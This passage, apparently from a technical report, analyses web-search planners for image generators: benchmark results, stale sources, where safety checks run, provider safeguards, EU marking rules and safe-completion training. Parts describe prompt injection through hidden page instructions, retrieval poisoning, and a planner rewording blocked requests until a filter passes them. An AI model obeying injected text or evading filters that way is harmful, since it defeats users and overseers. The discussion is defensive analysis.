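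A separate comparison breaks down the gain on Qwen-Image. Giving an untrained language model the search tools and a fixed procedure raised the score by 7.9 points. Training by imitation added 5.2 points, and reinforcement learning added another 3.4. But Qwen-Image accepts only text prompts, so the team used Qwen's editing model whenever there were reference pictures, and some of the 7.9 points may come from that switch. Gen-Searcher scored 26.35 when Li and colleagues ran it with a later edition of the editing model, which Feng and colleagues had avoided because it renders text less well.

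Nano Banana Pro generated the reference pictures that KnowGen treats as correct answers, so any made-up detail in them counts as right unless a human checker noticed it. This may also favour Nano Banana Pro's own entries. Gen-Searcher raised Qwen-Image's score from 0.62 to 0.77 on WISE, the benchmark of indirect requests on which BAGEL improved by writing out its reasoning.

### RS-Gen: four stages and no training

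*RS-Gen* (Bian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) achieved similar gains without any training. The system is a set of detailed instructions for an existing language model, which performs four roles in turn.

The first role works out which picture the user means by phrases such as "change its color to red". It must not fill in facts from memory, so that unchecked guesses don't enter the process. The second role decides whether the request needs research. If so, it writes a list of questions, and for any named person, product or event it has to ask about the appearance, even if the renderer can probably draw it without help. The third role answers the questions with web search, image search, a geographic database and a separate reasoning model, GPT-5.4. It has to identify a subject by name in text before it looks for pictures. The fourth role has the picture drawn, reviews it and orders corrections.

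Bian and colleagues added the roles one by one to Qwen-Image and measured the result on an updated version of WISE. The score rose from 0.510 to 0.550 with the first role, 0.585 with the second, 0.794 with the research role and 0.823 with the review. The research role can hand a problem to GPT-5.4 as well as search the web, so its gain of 0.209 doesn't measure the effect of search alone. The chemistry score rose from 0.25 to 0.70 when this role was added, but a strong language model could probably answer many school-level chemistry questions without the web.

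Two features of the design could let an error through. The reviewing role compares the picture with the refined prompt, so a false fact in that prompt will pass if the renderer draws it faithfully. The planner's instructions also allow it to substitute a picture of something very similar when it can't find a good one of the subject. That may be harmless for a species of fern, but with a car or a uniform, the user often cares about the small differences. Bian and colleagues don't report how often the planner uses a substitute.

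### Google's ratings with and without search

Developers of commercial systems rarely publish results with search switched off. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model's safety and performance document, is an exception. Google had people compare pictures from two models side by side and converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. On the usual Elo scale, a model whose rating is higher by $\Delta$ should win a comparison with probability

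$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

The table shows five of the nine tasks. The last column combines the two published margins, $a$ and $b$, as $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which assumes the errors in the two ratings are independent.

| Task | Thinking and search on | Plain version | Difference | Combined margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality of infographics | 1114 ± 14 | 1074 ± 12 | +40 | 18 |
| Overall preference | 1079 ± 7 | 1073 ± 5 | +6 | 9 |
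| Creative editing | 1023 ± 7 | 1031 ± 7 | −8 | 10 |
| General editing | 1065 ± 9 | 1047 ± 9 | +18 | 13 |
| Editing with one to three input pictures | 1037 ± 8 | 1016 ± 8 | +21 | 11 |

The 40-point lead on infographics corresponds to winning about 56 percent of comparisons. The differences in overall preference and creative editing correspond to win rates of about 51 and 49 percent.

Google doesn't define its margins. If they are 95 percent intervals, a difference larger than the combined margin is unlikely to be chance, and the gains on infographics and the last two editing tasks are large enough. If they are single standard errors, a difference should be about twice the combined margin, and only the infographics gain is large enough, at 40 against a threshold of 37. The differences in overall preference and creative editing are too small in either case, so the ratings don't show that thinking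 and search made creative editing worse. Google also lists an automatic rater for factuality among its methods but doesn't specify which results came from it.

The larger problem is that Google switched on thinking, text search and image search together. The infographics may have become more accurate because the model looked up figures, or because it worked out the content before drawing. BAGEL's results on WISE show that reasoning can produce a large gain without search. Search probably helped, since the model's knowledge ends in January 2025 and Google published the document in February 2026. Google would have to report results with thinking on and search off to show how much.

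Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) doesn't fill this gap, because it reports ratings only with search on. Its Elo rating of 1268 for infographics isn't comparable with the figures above, because such ratings depend on which models and tasks are included.

### Outdated pages and the wrong picture

A web search can return last season's team shirt instead of this season's. Li and colleagues measured this kind of error in image generation. They collected news from July 2026, identified newly introduced things such as team kits, cars, film costumes and album covers, and wrote 500 prompts that named each thing without describing it. To imitate the web as it was when the news broke, they limited searches to material published within three days of each article.

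They also made the test hard on purpose. For each subject, they retrieved eight pictures and kept the subject only if at least half showed something else. They excluded a T-shirt that the fashion model Winnie Harlow wore to the 2026 World Cup because only two of the eight pictures were wrong, but included her face-shaped handbag, for which six were wrong.

The best existing system, a search procedure called SCOPE running on GPT-6 Astra, found a usable picture of the right thing for 51.5 percent of prompts. Ranger-8B did so for 67.2 percent, but it had the advantage of being trained on prompts from the same pipeline, though from earlier months. The failures include searches that returned no usable picture, so the share of wrong references is smaller than the failure rates. Because of how the prompts were selected, these figures also don't give an error rate for everyday requests.

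The final pictures were often wrong too. Li and colleagues scored them from 0 to 100, with 80 points for drawing the right thing and 20 for the rest of the scene, so a picture of the wrong handbag in a perfect setting would get 20. With their built-in search, GPT-Image-2 scored 26.4 and Nano Banana Pro scored 26.1. Nano Banana Pro's score rose to 58.9 when it received Ranger's references instead, so it can evidently draw many of these things once it has the right picture to work from.

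A better renderer only partly makes up for a bad search. Li and colleagues gave three renderers the references from another planner, which were right for only 23.2 percent of prompts. The weakest renderer scored 22.5 and the strongest, Nano Banana Pro, scored 31.6.

Image search is slightly more likely to find a correct picture of something new a few days after its announcement. For 50 newly announced things, the top eight image results included a correct picture in 68 percent of searches within a day of the announcement, 76 percent on the third day and 80 percent on the seventh. A user who asks for a picture of that morning's news is therefore more likely to get an image made without a correct reference, and it will look as finished as any other.

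Errors in the text of web pages are harder to quantify. KnowGen's text score drops by the same amount for a wrong date on a poster whether the page was false, the planner misread the page or the renderer misspelled the date. Evidence on deliberately false pages comes from systems that answer questions in text. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tests planted texts that lead a language model to a wrong answer chosen by an attacker. *Vis-Poison* (2026) tests a similar attack with altered pictures, in systems that retrieve images to answer questions. An image planner reads the same kinds of material, so it is reasonable to expect the same weakness, but we can't assume the attacks would succeed at the same rates.

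### When the search was unnecessary

Even a correct reference can make an image worse. Wang and colleagues took 100 prompts that renderers already handled well and had a planner search the web for every gap it could name. Qwen-Image-2's average score fell from 70.7 to 60.4 out of 100, and two other renderers lost 5.5 and 7.9 points. Some of this decline might have happened without the searches, because prompts chosen for their good results tend to do somewhat worse on a second attempt.

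Wang and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In "concept corruption", a retrieved picture overrides something the renderer had learned correctly. In the "copy effect", the renderer copies the reference's background, layout or style along with the detail it needed. By the same measure, searching for everything did help on prompts that required outside knowledge. Qwen-Image-2's score rose from 37.2 to 45.3 on prompts that depended on a visual reference and from 22.9 to 32.1 on those that depended on text.

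A more selective search did better on all three groups, and even raised the score on easy prompts to 76.5. But here the system made one picture with search and one without for each prompt, then kept the better one. This makes a score below the version without search very unlikely, so the 76.5 overstates how well the planner decided when to search. These results make Gen-Searcher's rule that every request must include an image search look risky, although its benchmark consists of prompts that need one.

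Poor references don't harm every kind of generator. *PixARG* (2026) describes a method that starts the diffusion process from a retrieved picture and reduces the influence of unreliable matches. Even when the retrieved picture was almost unrelated to the prompt, the method improved the generated image's match to the prompt by 1.4 percent and its realism by 3.3 percent over Stable Diffusion 1.4, a weak baseline by current standards. In this method, a retrieved photograph of the wrong subject can still supply natural-looking structure, but that doesn't help a user who wants an image of a particular handbag.

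### Right facts, wrong drawing

Sometimes the planner finds the correct information but the renderer fails to draw it. In one example from Feng and colleagues, Gen-Searcher collected the right details for several characters, but Qwen's renderer mixed them up. Ranger's results give a rough measure of the renderer's effect. With the same references, Qwen's editing model scored 46.8 and Nano Banana Pro scored 58.9, so at least 12 points depended on the renderer.

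Cropping the reference reduces some of these errors. On 102 prompts where Ranger had cropped the subject from a larger picture, using the crop raised the score for drawing the right thing by 6.3 points with Qwen's model and 3.8 with Nano Banana Pro. Given the uncropped photograph of the face-shaped handbag, Qwen's model drew the bag with prominent eyebrows and oversized features. Some renderers also struggle with lettering. Google warns that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image does badly with small text and long paragraphs, where most of an infographic's facts appear.

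These errors are awkward for a reviewer because the reasoning trace and the sources are all correct. The mistake exists only in the pixels.

### Faces and designs that the user did not supply

Before image generators could search the web, they could draw a recognisable person only if they had learned the face in training or the user had uploaded a photograph. A planner with image search can find a photograph on its own. Gen-Searcher's instructions tell it to prefer image search when a prompt involves real people, and give a single person with a clear face as an example of a good reference.

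A user can request an image of a real person without naming them. For a request such as "the winner of last night's final with the trophy", the planner has to find out who won before it can look for a picture. A filter that checks the user's words for famous names would find nothing, because the name would first appear in the planner's text. The same filter would miss a request for a "famous pop star", which could get a recognisable face out of DALL·E 3. Leaving a face or an artist's work out of the training data is also much less effective, because the renderer can copy it from the reference image.

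The same applies to protected designs. Li and colleagues' categories include comic covers, film costumes and anime characters, and a picture gets full marks only if the logo, colours and distinctive parts match the original. One of Wang and colleagues' prompts puts a named Chinese celebrity in a 1970s farming scene, and its prompt-specific rubric gives 40 percent of the marks for her likeness. Feng and colleagues tell GPT-4.1 that all the people in the pictures are AI-generated, presumably so that it will not refuse to compare faces. For a user who has permission, or who is making a news graphic, this accuracy is the purpose of the tool. But training a planner to maximise such scores does not reward it for leaving a likeness out.

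None of these studies measures how often search introduces a face or a protected design that the user didn't ask for. The risk is an inference from how the systems work. The copy effect supports this inference because it shows that renderers copy unrequested parts of a reference.

### Instructions hidden in a page

A web page can contain text addressed to the language model reading it. The planner receives the user's request and the retrieved text in the same context, and it may treat a sentence from the page as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks* includes it among its tests on text systems, using planted instructions to give a particular answer.

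In an image generator, the planted instruction would have to pass through more steps. Gen-Searcher receives only another model's summaries of the pages it opens, and these might omit the instruction or repeat it. If the instruction reached the refined prompt, it could add an object or a slogan to the picture, or change which reference the planner chose. A reviewer could read an added slogan in the refined prompt, but might mistake a different choice of photograph for an ordinary error.

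The studies of Gen-Searcher, RS-Gen and Ranger do not report testing the planner on web pages written to mislead it, and neither do Wang and colleagues. Their benchmarks include pages that are confusing or out of date. So far, the evidence that image planners are vulnerable comes from text systems, and nobody has published how often a hidden instruction changes the finished picture.

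## Where safety checks can be placed

Suppose a volunteer asks an image generator for a leaflet on this week's changes to local polling places. The planner searches the web and finds the town council's list of changes, but it is from last year's election. The planner copies five addresses from the list, and the renderer draws them neatly on the page. Some voters who rely on the leaflet will go to the wrong building.

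The volunteer means no harm, and the leaflet contains no violence, nudity or hatred. Its only fault is that the addresses are out of date. To catch this error, a check has to compare the source's date with the week the user asked about. The table shows the path of this request from the user's words to the printed leaflet.

| Point | What a check there can read | What it lacks | Added delay | Result for the leaflet |
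|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's words, uploads and earlier messages | Anything the planner will find or add | Little or none | Passes |
| Reasoning trace | The planner's interpretation and any doubts it wrote down | Certainty that the picture will follow it | Grows with the length of the trace | Passes, unless the planner remarked on the date |
| Search queries | The names and facts the planner is looking for | The results | Very little | Passes |
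| Retrieved pages and pictures | Text, dates, faces, hidden instructions | Which parts the planner will use | Possibly large | Fails, if the check also has the request and today's date |
| Refined prompt and image inputs | The planned content in one place | The origin of each fact | One reading of the text and pictures | Passes |
| Finished image | Pixels and lettering | The sources and the user's purpose | The full length of the check | Passes |
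| Use after delivery | Marks in the file, complaints, the account's history | Most of what people do with the picture | None for the user | Passes, until someone complains |

### From the request to the search

A check on the request can stop a plainly harmful one before the system starts planning or drawing. It should let the leaflet through, because a filter strict enough to stop this request would also stop the council's own election office, which needs such leaflets.

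The reasoning trace shows how the planner interpreted the request, and may include names that the user never typed. In the leaflet case, the planner might write that the list is from last year but has probably not changed, and a monitor could act on that sentence. If the planner missed the date, the trace would mention only a list of polling places. A monitor that reads only the trace may therefore catch doubts the planner wrote down, but not mistakes it overlooked. Even when the trace is clear, the picture may not match it.

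A search query is only a few words long, so checking it is quick. The query is also the last point at which the system can stop information from leaving. A check could stop the planner from looking for photographs of a private person, or from sending a search engine a name it read in an uploaded document. For the leaflet, a query without a year would be a warning sign, and a simple rule could add the current year to any query about recent events. This would make the right list more likely to appear, but search engines also return old pages for such queries.

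### Comparing sources and dates

The retrieved page is the first point at which the leaflet's fault is visible. A date check would begin by turning "this week" into actual dates, for example Monday 7 to Sunday 13 December 2026. Call this period $W$. For each fact $f$ that the planner wants to use, the check then works out $V_f$, the period for which the source presents the fact as valid. It flags the fact if the two periods do not overlap:

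$$V_f\cap W=\varnothing$$

Last year's list applies to an election in 2025, so the check would flag all five addresses. The planner could then search again, ask the user for the current list, or decline to fill in the addresses.

Working out $V_f$ is the hard part. The publication date is not enough, because a list published in October can be correct for an election in December. Some websites print the current date at the foot of every page, however old the text is. Many pages have no date, and the developer has to decide whether to treat those as faulty. If so, the check will reject many correct pages about opening hours and bus routes.

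A second source helps only if it is independent. A local news site that copied last year's list would confirm the wrong addresses. If the council has published the new list in a form the search doesn't find, the check can flag the old list but can't supply the correct addresses.

The check also needs the request as input, because old sources are often the right ones. For example, a poster of the crowd at Woodstock should rely on pages about 1969. A filter that received only the web page could not distinguish this case from that of the leaflet.

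The delay depends on how much the check covers. Gen-Searcher allows up to eight tool calls per request, so checking every result in full could delay a request up to eight times. Checking only the passages from which the planner took facts would take less time, but the planner would then have to record where each fact came from.

A check for instructions hidden in a page has to run before the planner reads the page, because they can influence the planner as soon as it reads them. A date check can wait until the planner has chosen its facts.

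### The refined prompt and the finished image

The refined prompt combines all the planned content with any reference pictures. If the system uses a separate renderer, a check at this stage can examine nearly everything that will shape the picture before the system spends time drawing it. In a unified multimodal model, the same check covers less of what shapes the picture.

The refined prompt for the leaflet would contain a heading and five addresses, with nothing to show that the addresses are old. The planner could attach the source and its date to each address. A date check could then run on this short text without the pages the planner had read and rejected. The research systems covered earlier pass on notes about what to copy from each reference picture, but their papers don't describe a similar record for dates.

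A check on the finished image can catch the renderer's mistakes, such as a wrong digit in a house number. The reviewing role in Bian and colleagues' RS-Gen compares the image with the refined prompt, so it could find that digit. But if the refined prompt contained last year's addresses and the renderer copied them correctly, the reviewing role would approve the image.

New output formats make this check harder. A GIF could show a sentence one word per frame, and a check on a single frame would miss it. OpenAI's model draws the frames together, so a check could cover them all at once.

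SVG files, which store a picture as instructions for drawing shapes and text, add another step. According to OpenAI's *Create image*, a reference page for developers, an image model first draws a reference picture, and another model then writes the SVG. OpenAI says in its guide for developers that it filters all generated images, but it doesn't specify whether the filter checks the reference picture, the SVG or both. A filter that checked only the reference picture would miss any words that the second model changed.

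### How much waiting a check adds

Some checks can run while the system is doing other work. If a check takes $c$ seconds and runs at the same time as a step that takes $s$ seconds, the extra wait is

$$\max(0,\;c-s)$$

A one-second check on the request adds no wait if it runs alongside a planner that takes ten seconds. But if the check rejects the request, the system has wasted the planning and may already have sent a search query.

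A check on the finished image can't start until the drawing ends, so it adds to the user's wait. OpenAI doesn't publish how long its checks take. If one took two seconds, the wait would grow by a third for an image that takes six seconds to draw, and by less than 2 percent for one that takes two minutes.

Developers can show users partial images during generation. OpenAI says its output check examines the final image before the user sees it, but its guides do not explain whether partial images are also checked. If they are not, a user could see a rough version of an image that the system later blocks.

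Processing time and false positives also matter. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week. At that volume, a check that took one second of processor time per image would keep about 6,600 processors constantly busy. A check that wrongly blocked one harmless image in a thousand would block up to 4 million a week.

### OpenAI's documented layers

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the April version, which has checks on the request, the inputs to the image model and the finished picture. An upstream refusal turns down a request before it reaches the image model. Downstream blocking relies on a safety reasoning model, a separate multimodal model that checks text and pictures against written policy. It checks everything that goes into the image model, then the picture that comes out. If it finds a violation at either point, the user gets no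 picture.

The Images 2.5 card, from September 2026, keeps this arrangement but describes two of its parts differently. One is the source of the upstream refusals, which was "safety classifiers" in April and "LLM-based policy checks" in September, in which a language model judges the request. A classifier sorts text into categories that its developers fixed during training, while a language model can apply a policy written in ordinary text to cases that nobody anticipated. Developers can change that policy by editing the text, but a language model usually needs more computing time per request than a classifier. OpenAI doesn't report the separate effect of this change.

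The September card also adds a combined analysis of input pictures and prompts, meant to catch malicious edits. The prompt "change the date to 12 May", for example, is harmless with a party invitation but may be forgery with a doctor's certificate. The prompt and the certificate are each harmless alone, so a system that checked them separately could pass both. OpenAI's description of its safety reasoning model changed similarly. In April, OpenAI said it had trained the model to reason about content policies, and in September it added "prompt intent".

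The combined analysis suits the features introduced with Images 2.5. OpenAI said at the launch that users can now share a prompt for others to try with their own photographs, so the same prompt can come with very different pictures. Users can also draw a sketch as a guide or place comments directly on an image, which puts part of the instruction outside the typed prompt.

These layers cover some of the planner's work. The safety reasoning model checks "all text and image input provided to the image generation tool". This should include the refined prompt and any web photograph the planner attaches as a reference. It doesn't include a web page that only the planner reads, or a photograph that the planner describes in words instead of attaching.

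Neither card describes a separate check on retrieved pages or on the reasoning trace, although the April card presents live web search as part of the new thinking mode. OpenAI may still have one. A system card is a summary, and a company may leave out a safeguard so that attackers can't prepare for it. OpenAI may also document protections for ChatGPT's search and reasoning together with its language models.

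Error messages for developers follow the same division. When OpenAI blocks a picture, the message can list the stage as "input", "output" or "unknown". OpenAI defines an input block as one caused by the prompt or the request's other inputs. There is no value for planning or search, but this is weak evidence about ChatGPT because many developers use the image models without search.

The leaflet would probably pass every layer that the cards describe. Political content is one of the categories in OpenAI's tests, but nothing in the cards suggests that the safety reasoning model looks up facts or compares dates. It checks whether a picture breaks a policy, and a correct leaflet about polling places would look the same to it as this one. OpenAI tests the layers with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, so the 1.09 percent failure rate for the larger Images 2.5 model doesn't measure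 how the layers handle innocent requests with wrong sources.

### Google's cards

Google's cards list safeguards mostly by stage of development rather than by point in the pipeline. For Gemini 3 Pro Image, Google DeepMind lists dataset filtering, several forms of training, written safety policies and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". Only the last clearly applies to a live request. The card doesn't specify whether the filter checks the prompt, the plan, the sources or the finished picture, or how often it misses something.

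The February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image repeats this list item for item. It also reports results for a version of the model that can search for pictures, but lists no safeguard specific to retrieved pictures. For more detail on safety, Google DeepMind refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the language model that the image model is based on.

Google gives more detail about who did the testing. Specialist teams tried to make the models break the policies, and evaluators from outside the development team ran their own assessments. The image cards give no results from either, so readers can't compare Google's protection with OpenAI's.

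Both cards list the same six areas of harmful content:

- sexual abuse and exploitation of children
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as instructions for causing harm
- harassment
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus

Only the medical item is about whether a statement is true. A poster with a dangerously wrong dose could fall under it, but a leaflet listing last year's polling places would not fit any of the six items. An outdated address is a product accuracy defect, and safety teams may never test for it.

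Neither card mentions a watermark, but Google's developer guide to its Nano Banana models states that all their images contain one. A safeguard can therefore exist without appearing on a card, so OpenAI may also use checks that its cards don't mention.

### Who controls each point

In a consumer app such as ChatGPT or Gemini, the company controls every point where a check can run before the image is delivered. Users can edit their request, and they may see links or a summary of the planning. They can't add their own date check, but they can compare the leaflet with the council's website before printing it.

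A developer who uses OpenAI's Responses API can read the refined prompt, but in OpenAI's example, the prompt arrives in the same record as the completed picture. The developer can still withhold a bad picture from the user, but to check the refined prompt before drawing starts, the developer needs to run a separate planning step.

Developers who use their own planner control the request, the reasoning, the searches and the sources. They send only a finished description and any reference pictures to OpenAI's Image API. The date check is entirely their job, because OpenAI never receives the volunteer's request or the council's page. OpenAI still filters the description and the picture, and developers still can't read the image model's own planning.

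The developer can't switch OpenAI's filters off but can make them less strict. The "moderation" setting has a standard level and a "low" level with less filtering. According to OpenAI's guide, the standard level is meant to limit some categories of content that may be unsuitable for younger users. OpenAI introduced the setting in 2025, when it first offered its GPT-4o image technology to developers with the same guardrails as in ChatGPT.

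OpenAI can also tell developers the broad category of a blocked request, such as harassment or violence, but its error messages don't include the filter's internal scores. The category helps an honest developer explain a refusal. OpenAI's sample code responds to a harassment block with advice to focus on "neutral visual details instead". OpenAI tells developers not to resend a blocked request unchanged, but a planner could use the category to reword a harmful request repeatedly until one version passes.

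Repeated attempts leave a pattern. OpenAI asks developers whose apps serve individual people to send a "safety_identifier", a stable code for each end user that doesn't reveal the person's name, so that it can trace abuse to one user among the thousands who may share a developer's account. The field is optional in the Image API, so this works only if the developer fills it in. OpenAI may also require developers to verify their organisation before they can use the image models.

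Anyone can download an open-weights model and run it on their own computer, where they control every check and can remove them all. The original developer can influence safety only through the training data, any safety training built into the weights and the terms of the licence. Zhang and colleagues tested eight open generators and found that this protection was patchy. But a town council could also run an open planner and renderer and restrict the search to its own current election pages. For the leaflet, this would be safer than a commercial app with stronger filters against violence and nudity.

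### Marks and account review after delivery

After the user has the picture, a provenance mark (metadata or an invisible watermark) can still show that AI made it. OpenAI uses both.

The metadata follows C2PA, a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The generator attaches to the file a record that can identify the tool that made the picture. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the content and a cryptographic signature. If someone alters the picture or the record, the fingerprint or the signature no longer matches, and software can detect the change. But the record is easy to remove. A screenshot doesn't contain it, and many websites delete metadata from uploaded pictures.

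A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels, so it can survive when the metadata is gone. The Images 2.0 card mentions an invisible watermark, without naming its maker, and internal software for recognising OpenAI's pictures. The 2.5 card names SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, which OpenAI now uses in ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. The card doesn't make clear whether SynthID replaced the earlier watermark or joined it. A shared watermark should make detection simpler, since one detector could in principle recognise pictures from both companies.

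Watermarks have limits too. Heavy editing can weaken them, and a picture with no detectable watermark is not necessarily a photograph, because it may come from a generator that doesn't add them. A watermark in the pixels of the reference picture would not carry over to an SVG file made only of shapes and text, so the SVG would need a different kind of mark.

A mark would be of little use on the leaflet. Metadata disappears as soon as the volunteer prints it. Even if a voter could scan the paper and detect a watermark, it would show how someone made the picture, not whether the addresses are right. A correct leaflet from the election office would give the same result if the office used the same generator.

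A C2PA record can list "ingredients", the files that went into a picture. If the leaflet's record named last year's list as an ingredient, an editor who opened the file could notice the date. OpenAI's cards do not mention recording the planner's web sources as ingredients.

Account review looks for patterns across many requests. OpenAI monitors both during a request and afterwards. For biological misuse, the 2.5 card describes automated systems that work with human reviewers, and OpenAI suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern. Account review adds no delay for the user, but it can't take back a picture that someone has already downloaded.

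People can review only a tiny share of the output. If a reviewer needed ten seconds per picture, a week's 4 billion images would take about 11 million hours, or the full working week of nearly 280,000 people. Automated systems therefore have to select which images people review. Nothing in a single polite request for a leaflet would cause them to select it, and the first warning would probably come from a voter who found the polling place closed.

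### The EU's rules on marking and intimate imagery

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise it as made or altered by AI. The marking must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. The duty applies from 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market by then have until 2 December 2026 under a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus.

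The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other requirements, but not from Article 50. A company that releases an image generator with open weights must therefore include a way to mark its images. A user who runs the model at home may be able to delete the code that adds the mark.

Article 50 also requires organisations and professionals who use AI to produce a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A plain leaflet listing addresses would usually not meet this definition. The generator would still have to mark it, but the marking rule doesn't require anyone to check the addresses.

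The amendments ban AI-generated intimate imagery of people without their consent, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Labelling such a picture doesn't make it acceptable, so a provider has to rely on checks before delivery. The user may start with an ordinary photograph of a clothed person, which would pass any check on the photograph alone. The provider therefore needs to analyse the photograph together with the instruction, as OpenAI does, and to check the result before the user receives it.

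## When the planner turns a harmful request into a safe one

The checks covered so far can allow or block a request, but a planner can also change it. Suppose a cycling club asks for a helmet-safety poster with a realistic open head wound, and the service forbids gore. The planner can rewrite the prompt to show a cracked helmet on the road instead, and the club still gets a poster it can use. This is a safe completion, a harmless version of the request in place of full compliance or a refusal. OpenAI developed the method for written answers, and now credits it with a large drop in forbidden pictures when Images 2.0 runs in thinking mode.

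### Training on the answer, not the user's intent

OpenAI used to train its language models to judge from the prompt whether the user meant harm, and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the model's decision depended on wording. In the paper's example, o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, received two requests for the electrical settings needed to ignite a fireworks compound from a distance. It gave the full calculation when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a blunter version asked for the same numbers.

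The newer training is based on the safety of the answer instead. In the first of two stages, a language model receives a prompt and the written safety policy, and must either answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a short reason and some alternatives. A second model discards unsafe answers. The engineers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it.

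The second stage is reinforcement learning, with this reward for each answer:

$$R=h\cdot s$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer is helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal clearly and offers a useful alternative. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question gets $h=1$ and $s=0$, a bare refusal gets $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, and general guidance gets $h=0.6$ and $s=1$. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the guidance.

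The formula doesn't rule out small violations. An answer that slightly violates the policy ($s=0.7$) but is very helpful ($h=0.9$) earns 0.63, more than the guidance does. An answer that severely violates the policy earns nothing, however helpful it is.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, which is now based on whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier rather than whether the user is seeking advice or instructions. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to harm someone, even if the information is harmless.

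Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use and four answers to each. The model trained with safe completion was safer on prompts that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On plainly malicious prompts, it was about as safe overall as the other model, but its helpfulness was more than one point higher on a four-point scale. It broke the policy slightly more often on malicious requests about illegal acts. The team thinks these extra failures were mostly minor, which is what a reward that tolerates small violations would tend to produce.

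People who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts. They rated about 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30 percent.

The comparison between released models showed larger gains, but GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training. Among unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. OpenAI still uses the method for its language models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the company's safety document from October, has sections on safe completions for users in general and for those under 18.

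### From a safe answer to a safe picture

An image generator needs a planner to turn a harmful request into a safe one, because something has to write the substitute. A prompt filter can only pass or block the request for a head wound. An older diffusion model can push the picture away from an unwanted word such as "gore" at every step, but it can't work out that a cracked helmet would serve the club's purpose. ChatGPT could already leave a celebrity's name out of the caption it wrote for DALL·E 3. A planner that reasons about what the picture is for can choose from more replacements.

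Safe completion is harder to apply to pictures than to text. A model can make a written answer safer by keeping it general, for instance by describing a procedure without quantities. A picture has to show something specific, so the planner must replace the forbidden element, hide it or change the style. A written answer can also mention what it leaves out, but someone who sees a poster of a cracked helmet can't tell that the user asked for a wound.

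OpenAI's April card links to the company's page on safe completions in GPT-5 but doesn't explain how the training works for images. The reward might depend on the refined prompt, the finished picture or both. If it depended only on the refined prompt, the planner would learn to write harmless descriptions, but the safety of the picture would still depend on the renderer following them.

A more cautious option is to refuse but add an explanation and constructive alternatives, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes for language models. An image generator that did this would draw nothing, explain that the service doesn't allow realistic wounds, and offer the cracked helmet as an idea. The user would have to ask again, but would know what had changed.

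### The April 2026 test of Images 2.0

OpenAI tested both modes of Images 2.0 on adversarial prompts, which its staff had written to produce pictures that break its rules on violence, sexual content and other subjects. A grading model judged each picture ten times at a high reasoning setting, and OpenAI counted the picture as violating if the consensus was that it broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which violating pictures its checks would have caught. The prompt check judges the request, and the image check judges the picture. A check's recall is the share of violating pictures it catches.

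| Measure | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Recall of the image check | 598 of 685 (87.3%) | 357 of 464 (76.9%) |
| Recall of the prompt check | 529 of 685 (77.2%) | 222 of 464 (47.8%) |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Combined recall | 658 of 685 (96.1%) | 406 of 464 (87.5%) |
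| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outputs | 3,085 (99.1%) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

A safe output is a picture that either followed the policy or would have been stopped. The remaining pictures are the violating ones that a user would have seen:

$$\text{share shown}=\text{share produced}\times(1-\text{recall})$$

In instant mode, violating images that the checks missed made up 22.0 percent × 0.039, or about 0.87 percent of all images. In thinking mode, they made up 6.7 percent × 0.125, or about 0.84 percent. Thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often, but the checks missed them more than three times as often, so the two effects almost cancelled out. The gap of 0.03 percentage points is not statistically meaningful, since chance alone could easily shift it by 0.2 points or more.

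If the checks had caught the same share of violating pictures in thinking mode as in instant mode, users would have seen violating pictures in about 0.26 percent of cases (6.7 percent × 0.039). The drop in recall therefore erased about 95 percent of the improvement thinking mode could have had over instant mode.

At the same rates, thinking mode would have produced about 208 violating pictures in 3,112 images, the number in the instant test. The checks would have caught 182 of them and missed 26. In instant mode, they caught 658 and missed 27. Thinking mode therefore reduced violating pictures by 477, but only one fewer got past the checks. On these prompts, the planner mostly prevented pictures that the checks would have stopped anyway.

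Turning a harmful request into a safe one still has some value. If the checks failed entirely, 22.0 percent of images made in instant mode would violate the policy, compared with 6.7 percent in thinking mode. The planner also reduces how often users have an image blocked. The checks would have stopped 21.1 percent of all instant-mode images for breaking the policy but only 5.8 percent in thinking mode, and many of the users who avoided a block got a picture they could use. OpenAI similarly describes thinking mode as producing fewer bad images before the checks run.

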